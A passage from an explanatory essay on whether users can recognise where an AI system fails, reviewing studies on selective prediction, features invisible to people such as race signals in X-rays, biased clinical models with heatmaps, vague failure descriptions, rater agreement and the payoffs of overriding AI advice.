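This is higher than a only when a is below 1/k. For hotel reviews, k is 2, so even someone with no idea which option is right gains by rejecting the AI's answer when its accuracy is below 50%, as it was in both regions. For exam questions, k is 4, and the threshold falls to 25%.

None of the subjects on the information card that participants saw came close to that threshold. The AI was least accurate on global facts, at 42%. Someone who recognised a question as being about global facts, rejected the AI's answer and guessed another would be right only 19% of the time. Real participants did better than that, answering 52.8% of questions correctly by themselves. The AI was wrong far more often on elementary mathematics than on marketing or psychology, but it was still right 60% of the time, so an average participant would probably do worse by overriding it.

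GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations may also have partly served the same purpose as the labels. Mozannar and colleagues note that the explanations often expressed uncertainty, for example by pointing out that a question lacked the information needed to answer it. A participant who read such an explanation was already warned about that particular question, whatever they remembered about its subject.

The problem is worse if the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 people judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The researchers used only photographs that an AI was too uncertain to classify, chosen so that its best guess was right on exactly half of them. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message, and 61.9% when they were told that the AI had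 left the decision to them but were not shown its guess. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder.

But the extra effort did not help with the photographs that the AI had got wrong. When people couldn't see its guess, they were right on about 50% of these, no better than chance, and on about 66% of those the AI had got right. An animal that is too distant or well hidden for the AI is often too difficult for a person as well. Nor could people work out the answer from knowing that the AI was unsure, because when a guess is right half the time, reversing it is no more accurate than accepting it.

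*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that professionals with relevant training face the same difficulty. In the study, 259 hospital clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI gave a separate prediction for each cause. For one group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to replace every wrong prediction with a message that the model "defers to you". They also replaced a few correct predictions, about 11% of all those replaced.

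These clinicians saw no prediction, so they did not have to recognise a weak case or overrule the AI. They chose correctly on 55% of these decisions, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and a baseline of 62% without any AI. The fall from 62% to 50% was statistically significant, but the fall to 55% was not.

Even if clinicians had spotted every wrong prediction and disregarded it completely, they would still have made the wrong decision 38% of the time, the baseline rate. Removing the wrong predictions recovered about five of the 12 points lost to them.

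The message may explain some of the remaining errors. When the AI withheld its prediction, clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, up from 31% without AI, while unnecessary treatment stayed at about 40%. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, although all of them had earlier ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this.

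### Reading a result of "no improvement"

These experiments show that recognition is not always the only obstacle, but they cannot show that it is a small one. The trained exam takers scored nearly the same with and without recommendations, which could happen at almost any hit rate because accuracy can stay flat when users have no better answer than the AI's.

A more informative test would give people a correct answer whenever they overrode the AI, as the "compute" button did in the assembly-line game. Everyone would learn the same accurate failure description, and half would also see it attached to each case it covers. If the group with labels accepted fewer errors without making more unnecessary overrides, the difference would measure how many errors the other group accepted because they didn't recognize that the description applied.

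## What if users cannot see the features that define the failure region?

Users can match a case to a failure description only if they can perceive the features it mentions. Sometimes nobody could find those features by studying the case, even if the description is true and exact and the user remembers it clearly.

### Missing, imperceptible or impossible to judge

The feature may be missing from what the user sees. Some AI models for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays have relied on markings typical of portable machines in intensive care instead of signs of the disease. Such a model is likely to misdiagnose patients without pneumonia who were X-rayed on a portable machine, and patients with pneumonia who were X-rayed on another kind of machine. A radiologist who sees the whole image may notice the marking, but a doctor who receives only the model's output doesn't know which machine was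 used.

In other cases the feature is on the screen but too fine for people to see. Image models respond to patterns spread over thousands of pixels, and some of these patterns mean nothing to a person even at full magnification.

Users may also see everything relevant and be unable to judge it. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026), a survey of 63 computer engineering students, one student described asking a chatbot for a scientist's biography and getting dates, education and achievements, some of which were wrong or invented. Language models tend to be less reliable on facts that appeared rarely in their training text. The student could read the scientist's name but had no way to tell how often it appeared in that text.

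Questions about recent events pose a similar problem. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Sadat Alavi, 2026) lists outdated training data among the factors associated with false medical answers. Suppose a user knows that a model is unreliable on anything that changed after its training ended. To apply this to a question about a drug's dose, the user needs to know when the training ended and when the recommended dose last changed. Developers often publish the date training ended, but someone who has to ask about the dose probably doesn't know when it last changed.

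### How a sharp region comes to look random

An AI whose failures follow a strict rule can still seem erratic if users can't see the feature the rule depends on. Suppose a hospital's AI fails on every image from machine B, which takes 20% of the images, and is right on all the others. The doctor knows this rule, but her screen doesn't show which machine took the image. She can only see whether the image is grainy, which is true of 70% of images from machine B and 20% of images from other machines.

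The chance that a noisy image comes from machine B is

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.14 / 0.30 = 47%

The table shows what this means for 1,000 images.

| | From machine B (AI wrong) | From other machines (AI right) | Share from machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| Not noisy | 60 | 640 | 9% |

The AI gets slightly more than half of the noisy images right, and the doctor can't see what separates its successes from its failures. It also fails on about one in 12 clean images without warning. Bansal and colleagues call this gap between what the model uses and what the person sees a representation mismatch. They list it as one of three reasons an error boundary can be *stochastic*, meaning that no description in the user's terms cleanly separates errors from correct outputs.

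If the doctor flags every noisy image, her hit rate is 70% and her false alarm rate is 20%. She can raise the hit rate only by flagging clean images too, and she can't tell which of those the AI gets wrong. To reach a hit rate of 90%, she would have to flag all the noisy images and two thirds of the clean ones, chosen at random, which would raise her false alarm rate to 73%.

In the assembly-line game, accepting a right output earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents. Accepting everything would earn nothing, because the losses on machine B would cancel the gains elsewhere. Flagging the noisy images would earn $16.00, which is the best the doctor can do. Flagging enough images for a 90% hit rate would earn only $5.33. A colleague who could see the machine's name would earn $32.00 with the same rule and no more skill, so the missing information is worth $16.00.

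The doctor cannot remove this limit by studying the images longer, because 30% of the images from machine B carry no sign of where they came from. If she noticed another difference between the machines, she could combine it with the noise and do better, but she would catch every image from machine B without false alarms only if the visible signs together identified the machine. Otherwise she needs information from outside the image, such as the technician's log.

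Noise can also stop being a useful sign even if the rule remains true. If the other machines aged until 70% of their images were noisy too, a noisy image would be no more likely than any other to come from machine B. A doctor who had learned to watch for noise would then flag 700 of every 1,000 images, and the AI would be right on 560 of them.

### Patterns that radiologists cannot see

Machine B is invented, but radiology has a well-documented case of AI detecting something that experts cannot see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.91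 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they still did well on images from hospitals not represented in the training data.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the models were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows, hardly affected performance. Differences in equipment didn't explain the result either, because models trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital performed about as well.

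Models could also predict race from severely degraded images. In most cases, they performed almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but models trained on them still predicted race well. The team never isolated the feature responsible, so nobody could teach a doctor to look for it.

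Gichoya and colleagues base their claim about experts on a widespread belief among radiologists that reading race from such images is almost impossible, and on their own inability to see anything in the filtered ones, rather than on a scored test of radiologists. They also did not establish any new differences in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups. Their study shows that a model can pick up a feature that people can't see, but not that the feature determines where a diagnostic model errs.

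Other work makes that second step plausible. Gichoya and colleagues cite an earlier study in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than they did white and male patients. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes later research on models that detect fluid build-up, collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts. Most of these models were more accurate for some groups than for others, and they could predict race, gender and age.

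The finding on race does not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that models predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and the race predictions did not generalize well to other institutions. The researchers concluded that the models were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

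A radiologist who was told that a model misses more disease in Black patients could check a patient's race in the record. But if the errors depend on the image pattern, recorded race is only a proxy for it, as noise was for machine B. Some Black patients' images would lack the pattern and some white patients' images would have it, so the radiologist would misjudge those cases even after applying the failure description correctly.

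### Clinicians who saw heatmaps of a biased model

One proposed remedy is to show users what the AI is responding to. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), who later studied withheld predictions, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to have caused each patient's breathing failure. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers deliberately used a biased model.

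In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

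| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to a baseline of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps may therefore have recovered a good part of the loss or none of it, but probably not all of it.

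Nobody told these clinicians the failure conditions. The experiment tested whether they could discover a bias from a few predictions and pictures, so it is not evidence that people overlook a condition they know. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants did not even know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

Age is also easy to recognise once someone knows it matters. A clinician who had read "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over" could have checked every patient's age. Working from the heatmap was much harder, because she had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A heatmap shows where in the image a model found its evidence, but not the conditions under which the model fails.

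### What the 55% figure measures

A chatbot often gives no visible sign of its failure region, so users must judge the answer itself. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) reports that 137 trainee general practitioners in China had an accuracy of 55% at spotting AI hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported output). The trainees read GPT-4o's answers and explanations for a medical examination and marked each as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

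Trainees caught a median of only 26% of the hallucinations and accepted a median of 86% of the correct answers. The 55% figure is their accuracy across all answers. Half of those answers were correct, so a trainee who accepted everything would have been 50% accurate. The paper uses "hit" for accepting a correct answer, so its 86% hit rate doesn't measure how many errors trainees found.

The trainees were trusting, but more suspicion would not have helped them much. Signal detection theory measures how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart by

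d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the trainees averaged 0.39. In the simplest version of the theory, someone with that d′ who balanced trust and suspicion as well as possible would judge about 58% of answers correctly. Nearly all of the shortfall came from being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

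Results from the clinical-cases part of the examination support the same point. Experts judged only 44.2% of GPT-4o's responses in this part to be sound, compared with 80.1% overall. The trainees applied a stricter standard here, where the AI was weaker, but they were also worse at telling which of its answers were wrong.

The result is weak evidence of how often informed users recognize failures. Nobody had taught the trainees where GPT-4o fails, and 35% had never used AI. Rejecting a wrong answer also required medical knowledge they were still learning. The average excludes five questionnaires in which every answer was correct. Including them would have raised it to about 57%.

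Experts don't find hallucinations easy to classify either. In a 2025 evaluation of medical hallucinations, one of the studies Heydari and Sadat Alavi review, the evaluators agreed with one another only moderately.

### What people go by instead

Users who can't see the relevant feature have to decide using whatever they can see. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked their students how they identify hallucinations and sorted the 96 useful comments. About half described judging the answer directly, most often by whether it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Other signs were excessive length, vagueness and a lack of sources. The remaining 46% described checking the answer, usually against another source but sometimes by asking the same model again.

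Students look for signs of error in the text, but a false answer may show none. One student described code that looked right and failed only when run. Many also pictured the chatbot as a search engine that makes things up when its "database" lacks the answer. That is a misconception, but it leads students to the sensible question of whether the model is likely to know the answer. They cannot check what the model knows, and often judge by how obscure or difficult the question seems.

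Users' confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether they are right. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and their confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

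The most important substitute is probably the user's own sense of difficulty. People expect an AI to succeed on what they find easy and fail on what they find hard. This works well for judging other people, because someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always do simple sums. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) found that people apply the same reasoning to AI. Participants expected the AI to do worse on standardised mathematics questions that humans find harder, and they also relied on human difficulty when revising their expectations after seeing the AI's results. However, the AI's performance on these questions was uncorrelated with human difficulty.

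The habit is part of a broader tendency to assume that AI resembles people. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in decision problems. On average, they overestimated how closely its choices matched those of human participants.

### How one answer shapes expectations about the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from what they have seen a model do. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school and university subjects, law and logical puzzles.

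People's estimates did not change for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. People generalised only between questions they saw as related, and consistently enough that a program could predict from the text which pairs would change their estimates. The researchers favoured such pairs to get enough useful data, so the collection overstates how often people generalise.

An example from the paper shows how this can make a better model do worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose a user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but sees the second solve multivariable problems and trusts it with all mathematics. If the user has equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first model makes no errors on the questions it receives, and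 the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

Vafa and colleagues found signs of this with real models. They used their data to predict which questions people would give to each model after a short interaction. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, the largest models of the time could do worse than smaller ones because people became overconfident about them. These choices were simulated, and respondents had seen only one answer before revising each estimate. They were also still forming a mental model of the AI and had no description of its failures to apply.

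In the same year, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that questions people found easy also tended to be easier for language models. But they found no level of difficulty low enough to be safe for users, where either the models made no errors or people reliably spotted them.

### Does human difficulty predict the failures of newer models?

Research from 2026 also finds that how hard a task is for people is a useful guide for some tasks and a poor one for others. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer tasks and compares their results with the time a skilled person would need.

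| Estimated time for a skilled person | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

A task that takes a person a long time is therefore only 1.7 times as likely as a quick one to be hard for an agent. In the machine B example, the AI was more than five times as likely to fail on a noisy image as on a clean one. According to the paper, the share of hard tasks is high even among quick ones because they require perception and interaction with the screen. People do both so easily that they may not count them as part of the task.

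How hard a task is for people can even mislead users about where a model will fail. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on tasks that economists use to require effort from participants in experiments. The models averaged 100% on addition, which economists have traditionally regarded as demanding. They struggled to count zeros in an image, which is tedious for people but needs little thought. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise listed counting objects in an image among the seemingly simple tasks that leading systems still struggled with. Models improve quickly and may since have lost these weaknesses, but at the time, a user who checked the sums and trusted the counts would have checked the wrong outputs.

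In an April 2026 experiment, Anthis and colleagues found no clear evidence that errors on easy tasks damage people's trust in an AI more than errors on hard ones. They had expected this effect, which would follow if people rely so heavily on difficulty. Participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.161).

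This is consistent with the evidence that people use difficulty to predict errors. Participants could have learned that the AI failed on simple diagrams, bid less for those and more for complex ones, and ended up with the same average bid. The difficulty of the failed tasks did significantly affect their answers to a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that how people respond to an AI's uneven abilities depends on whether the pattern of errors matches what they expected and how clearly they can see it. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet people use them without hesitation because the pattern is clear. In the experiment, difficulty depended on the number of boxes in a diagram and whether they formed a simple chain, which anyone could see. The pattern was therefore about equally clear whether the AI failed on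 easy diagrams or on hard ones. The doctor with images from machine B cannot see the feature that predicts failure, and with more experience she would only learn more precisely how often the AI fails on noisy images.

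## What if the failure region has no sharp edge?

Users can see every relevant feature of a case and still be unsure whether a failure description covers it. The description may be vague, as in "complex questions". Even when the wording is clear, the case may be borderline, like a question about seaweed when the AI is known to do badly on plants. If the AI errs only some of the time in a failure region, users can still tell just as easily whether a case belongs to it, but the region is harder to learn and the right response is less obvious.

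### Vague words in machine-written descriptions

Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could rediscover groups of questions that language models were already known to answer badly. GPT-4o described what the failed questions had in common, and another model scored how well each description matched the known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

| Known group | Machine-written description | Score |
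|---|---|---|
| Multiplying and dividing fractions | "contains a mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division" | 4 |
| Multiplying and dividing fractions | "requires careful interpretation of word problems involving sequential operations on fractions" | 3 |
| Multiplying and dividing fractions | "requires operations involving complex fraction arithmetic, especially addition and subtraction" | 2 |
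| Abstract algebra | "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, distinct from basic arithmetic" | 3 |
| Virology | "requires knowledge of specific medical or biological terms" | 2 |

Anyone can see whether a problem mixes fractions with whole numbers, but readers can disagree about whether it needs "careful interpretation" or whether its arithmetic is "basic". The virology description is easy to apply but far too broad, since nearly every health question contains medical or biological terms.

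GPT-4o wrote the description "complex fraction arithmetic" even though its prompt told it to avoid vague language and gave "complex" as an example of a word not to use. The phrase is also ambiguous. In mathematics, a complex fraction has another fraction in its numerator or denominator, so the description could refer to difficult arithmetic with fractions or to arithmetic with that particular kind of fraction.

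People write vague descriptions too. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked participants to describe groups of photographs on which an image model failed. They warned against phrases like "small tennis rackets" because another person couldn't tell which rackets counted as small, and suggested "tennis rackets designed for children" instead. That is clearer, but it describes a different group, because it leaves out an adult's racket that looks small only because it was photographed from across the court.

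An exact rule that replaces a loose description can also miss most of the cases. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) tried to find the hotel reviews that discussed location. Searching for the word "location" found only 6% of them. The researchers then read some of the missed reviews and added terms such as "walk", "close to" and "neighborhood", which raised the share to 65%. A user who applied either rule perfectly would still miss at least a third of the reviews about location.

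### Borderline cases of a clear concept

Even a well-chosen description leaves some cases undecided. One participant in the study by Johnson and colleagues wrote "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", which sounds clear. When the researchers sorted new photographs by this description, they excluded those of people standing beside a giraffe with no food in sight but included those of a giraffe chewing while people stood nearby. Someone else could reasonably have decided either case differently.

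The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement among philosophers that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. By this definition, "complex" and "feeding a giraffe" are both vague, but "complex" is more so. Most photographs clearly do or don't show people feeding a giraffe, whereas a large share of exam questions could be called either complex or not complex.

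In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) showed that judgements of borderline cases are unstable. Thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. The students knew what "furniture" meant. Similarly, people who understand a failure description may still be inconsistent in judging which cases fit it.

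Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, separate two reasons for such disagreements. People may use the same criterion with different cut-offs. If a sport has to be physically demanding, one person may count both hiking and darts, and a stricter one only hiking. Or people may use different criteria. Someone who thinks a sport needs rules and competition will count darts before hiking. In their statistical model, the chance that a person places an item in a category is

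P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

where β is how well the item meets the criterion, θ is the person's cut-off, and α sets how steeply the chance rises as β passes θ. People who share a criterion share the values of β and differ only in θ. People with another criterion need a different set of βs, because they would rank the items in a different order. When the researchers fitted the model to the answers of 250 students on eight categories, they found both kinds of disagreement.

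People may disagree about both where to draw the line for "complex questions" and what "complex" means. Two users may agree that it refers to the number of steps in the solution, but one may draw the line at three steps and the other at six. A third may think it refers to advanced concepts, and so count a one-line question about cyclic groups as complex but not a long chain of additions. Cut-offs can also depend on who is judging. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old will differ over who is "old", so two doctors told to be wary of the AI's advice on young patients may apply the warning to different patients.

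More effort can settle some borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body-mass index and, if that is inconclusive, consult a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no method could settle the question. A user unsure whether a review has "fewer than 50 words" can count them, but no comparable method settles whether a question needs careful interpretation.

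### Measuring whether anyone can judge membership

Researchers can test whether a description is usable by asking two people to sort the same cases by it independently. If the two often disagree, a user's hit rate means little, because there is no settled answer to compare hers with.

The simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. When a category is rare, two raters will agree on most cases just by leaving them out of it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

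κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater had assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports 94% agreement between two sets of labels for a type of failure called "the drift", but a kappa of only 0.32. If both sets used the label equally often, these figures imply that each applied it to about 4.6% of cases and that both applied it to the same case only about 1.6% of the time. A user whose judgments matched one set exactly would therefore catch only about 35% of the cases labeled as drift in the other.

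*AlphaDiana* (2026) had two people label the errors in records of AI agents at work. They agreed on 85.0% of decisions in a subset screened for common evidence, but in the main comparison, only about 55% of the error labels that either person assigned matched the other's.

Raters can also be inconsistent with themselves. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators labelled the errors in AI-written narration for videos, then labelled some of the clips again. In Italian, kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing, 0.29 for "bad character description" and 0.19 for "missing name". Only a third of the "missing name" labels from the first pass reappeared in the second, although that category sounds more factual than "bad character description". The annotators may have been unsure when a name was needed, or they may have overlooked that it was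 missing, and either would lower kappa.

Discussing the definitions helps people agree on which cases fit them. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classifying language models' failures compared their labels and discussed what the categories meant, after which they agreed on 83.3% of failure patterns. Ordinary users read a failure description without that discussion.

Another approach is to ask people how certain they are instead of asking for a yes or no. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked three online workers how certain they were that a description was true of a text, then averaged their answers into a score between 0 and 1. This keeps information that a yes or no would lose, although a score near 0.5 may mean either that all three workers were unsure or that they were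 confident and disagreed.

### Learning a region that has exceptions

The objects in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game avoid all these difficulties because their features, such as size, shape and colour, are easy to see and identify. The researchers could therefore vary the failure region itself and see how well players learned it.

Each condition had 25 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid an average of $20 an hour. In every round, an AI called Marvin advised them on whether an object was defective, with the payoffs given earlier (+4 cents for accepting right advice, −16 for accepting wrong advice, 0 for pressing "compute"). Nobody told the workers when Marvin would fail, so they had to work it out from the results of each round.

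On average, the workers did learn, and the gap between their earnings and the best possible earnings shrank as the game went on. But the learning could be uneven. In one worker's game, Marvin failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its advice on small blue ones and losing money. She eventually learned to override the blue ones, then slipped on a red one again. She treated all small circles alike only after that, and most of her mistakes came before round 45.

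Her early rule was too narrow. If half of the small circles were red, "small red circles" would catch half of the failures and raise no false alarms. Bansal and colleagues also describe rules that are too broad, such as "all small shapes", which would catch every failure but raise false alarms on small squares. Both rules are partly right, and every small red circle would seem to confirm them.

The researchers then varied how many conditions defined the region, a property they call parsimony. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. The colours and shapes in the rule varied between workers (blue circles instead of red squares, for instance), so the result doesn't depend on one colour or shape being more eye-catching.

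However, workers scored higher with longer rules when the researchers joined more requirements with "and" and kept the number of visible features constant. The researchers explain that the added requirements made the errors more specific. A narrower failure region may also have left fewer rounds in which workers could lose 16 cents, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the rule was easier to discover. Scores generally fell as the objects gained more features, because workers had more possible rules to consider.

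In the last experiment, Marvin sometimes departed from its failure pattern. In practice, this can happen if the failure region depends on hidden features, the developers chose a simpler model that gets some unusual cases wrong, or the outcome is partly unpredictable. The table shows the four versions and the average payoff for accepting Marvin's advice, calculated from the game's rewards.

| Marvin wrong inside the region | Marvin wrong outside it | Payoff for accepting inside | Payoff for accepting outside |
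|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the three versions where Marvin never failed outside the region, the share of workers who chose the best action rose over time to 100%, though exceptions inside the region made Marvin harder to trust. In the version where Marvin failed both inside and outside the region, the share stayed close to 50%.

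Errors both inside and outside the region make the pattern much harder to find. When Marvin fails only inside the region, a single failure proves that the object belongs to it, but when errors occur on both sides, no single round can prove whether an object belongs. If a quarter of the objects were in the region, more than a third of Marvin's errors would fall outside it, and a worker who looked for a feature shared by all the errors would not find one.

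Yet the table also suggests that some of the workers who seemed not to have learned may just have been cautious. The best policy in all four versions is to override inside the region and accept outside it. But in the last version, accepting outside the region earns only 1 cent on average, so a worker who pressed "compute" every time would give up very little there.

These experiments measure how well people discover a region, not how well they apply a description they already have. A worker told "Marvin fails on small circles" could have played almost perfectly from the start. The results therefore can't show how often informed users miss a case, or whether people who have been told a rule would abandon it after seeing Marvin get a few small circles right. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones. That probably removed some honest slow learners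 too, so the typical player may have done worse than these results suggest.

### Are the groups that people infer real?

Outside a game, people who infer a failure region from examples may settle on one that doesn't exist. Johnson and colleagues tested this with 15 computer science students who had some background in machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, including giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs, with the model's failures marked, and wrote a description of the group of photographs on which they thought the model did badly. Two algorithms designed to find weak spots had chosen some of the sets, and the rest were random collections of failures.

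The researchers then looked for new photographs that matched each description. They found enough to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. By that standard, 70 of the 136 (51%) were correct.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
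|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% |
| PlaneSpot algorithm | 49% |
| Domino algorithm | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random failures was statistically significant. The overall figure also depends on how the researchers chose the new photographs and the comparison sample. Two other reasonable methods gave 37% and 68%, but the ranking of the three sources stayed the same.

A description that fitted more of the photographs was no more likely to be correct. For the algorithms' sets, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Suppose, for example, that a model misses 20% of giraffes whether or not there are trees in the picture, and that 80% of giraffe photographs contain trees. In a typical set of 20 failures, 16 will contain trees, so "giraffes near trees" fits the set well even though the model is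 no worse on those photographs than on other giraffe photographs. The students did see 40 random photographs of each object, which could have shown them which features were common. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms add to the problem by picking out the failures within a group and leaving out its successes.

The three students who described each set also often disagreed. For 75% of the algorithms' sets, at least one student's description differed in meaning from the others, and for 30% all three differed. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the researchers counted two descriptions as matching if either of two annotators thought they meant the same thing.

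No replication of the study appears to have been published. *HiBug2* (2025), a paper on finding groups of errors, cites it for the point that people label the same data in very different ways, but doesn't repeat the test. The 51% is a rough estimate because the study used only 15 students and one type of task, but it suggests that people who say they have worked out where an AI fails are quite often wrong about the region. When they are wrong, perfectly recognising the cases in the region they have in mind would not help them.

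### When to act on a membership judgement

Even a correct judgement about a real region doesn't settle whether to override the AI. That also depends on the payoffs. If accepting right advice gains g, accepting wrong advice loses l, and overriding is worth nothing either way, accepting pays when the chance of an error is below

g / (g + l)

For the assembly-line game, this gives the 20% threshold used earlier, so accepting pays only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. The threshold would be 50% if a wrong answer cost 4 cents, and 4% if it cost 96 cents.

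Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of ordinary cases and 10% of cases in some region. It is five times as likely to fail there, so the region is worth describing, but accepting its advice still earns 2 cents a case on average. A user who recognises every case in the region and always overrides the AI loses money by doing so. Now suppose the AI is wrong on a third of cases in the region. This corresponds to the error ratio of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used as their threshold for teaching. Accepting then loses 2.7 cents a case on average, and she should override. The same description could fit both regions, so she also needs to know the error rate.

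The error rate also determines how sure she needs to be that a case belongs. Let q be the chance that it does, e₁ the AI's error rate inside the region and e₀ its error rate outside. The risk on this case is qe₁ + (1 − q)e₀, which exceeds 20% when

q > (0.20 − e₀) / (e₁ − e₀)

The table applies this to regions of different strength, with an error rate of 2% outside.

| Error rate inside the region | Payoff for accepting a clear member | Override if the chance of membership is above |
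|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.0 cents | never |
| 33⅓% | −2.7 cents | 57% |
| 60% | −8.0 cents | 31% |
| 90% | −14.0 cents | 20% |

If the AI nearly always fails in the region, the user should override it even on cases that probably fall outside the region, but if it fails there a third of the time, she should override it only on cases that probably fall inside. A user who overrides the AI only when a case is probably in the region will accept too many of its answers on doubtful cases from the regions where it is worst.

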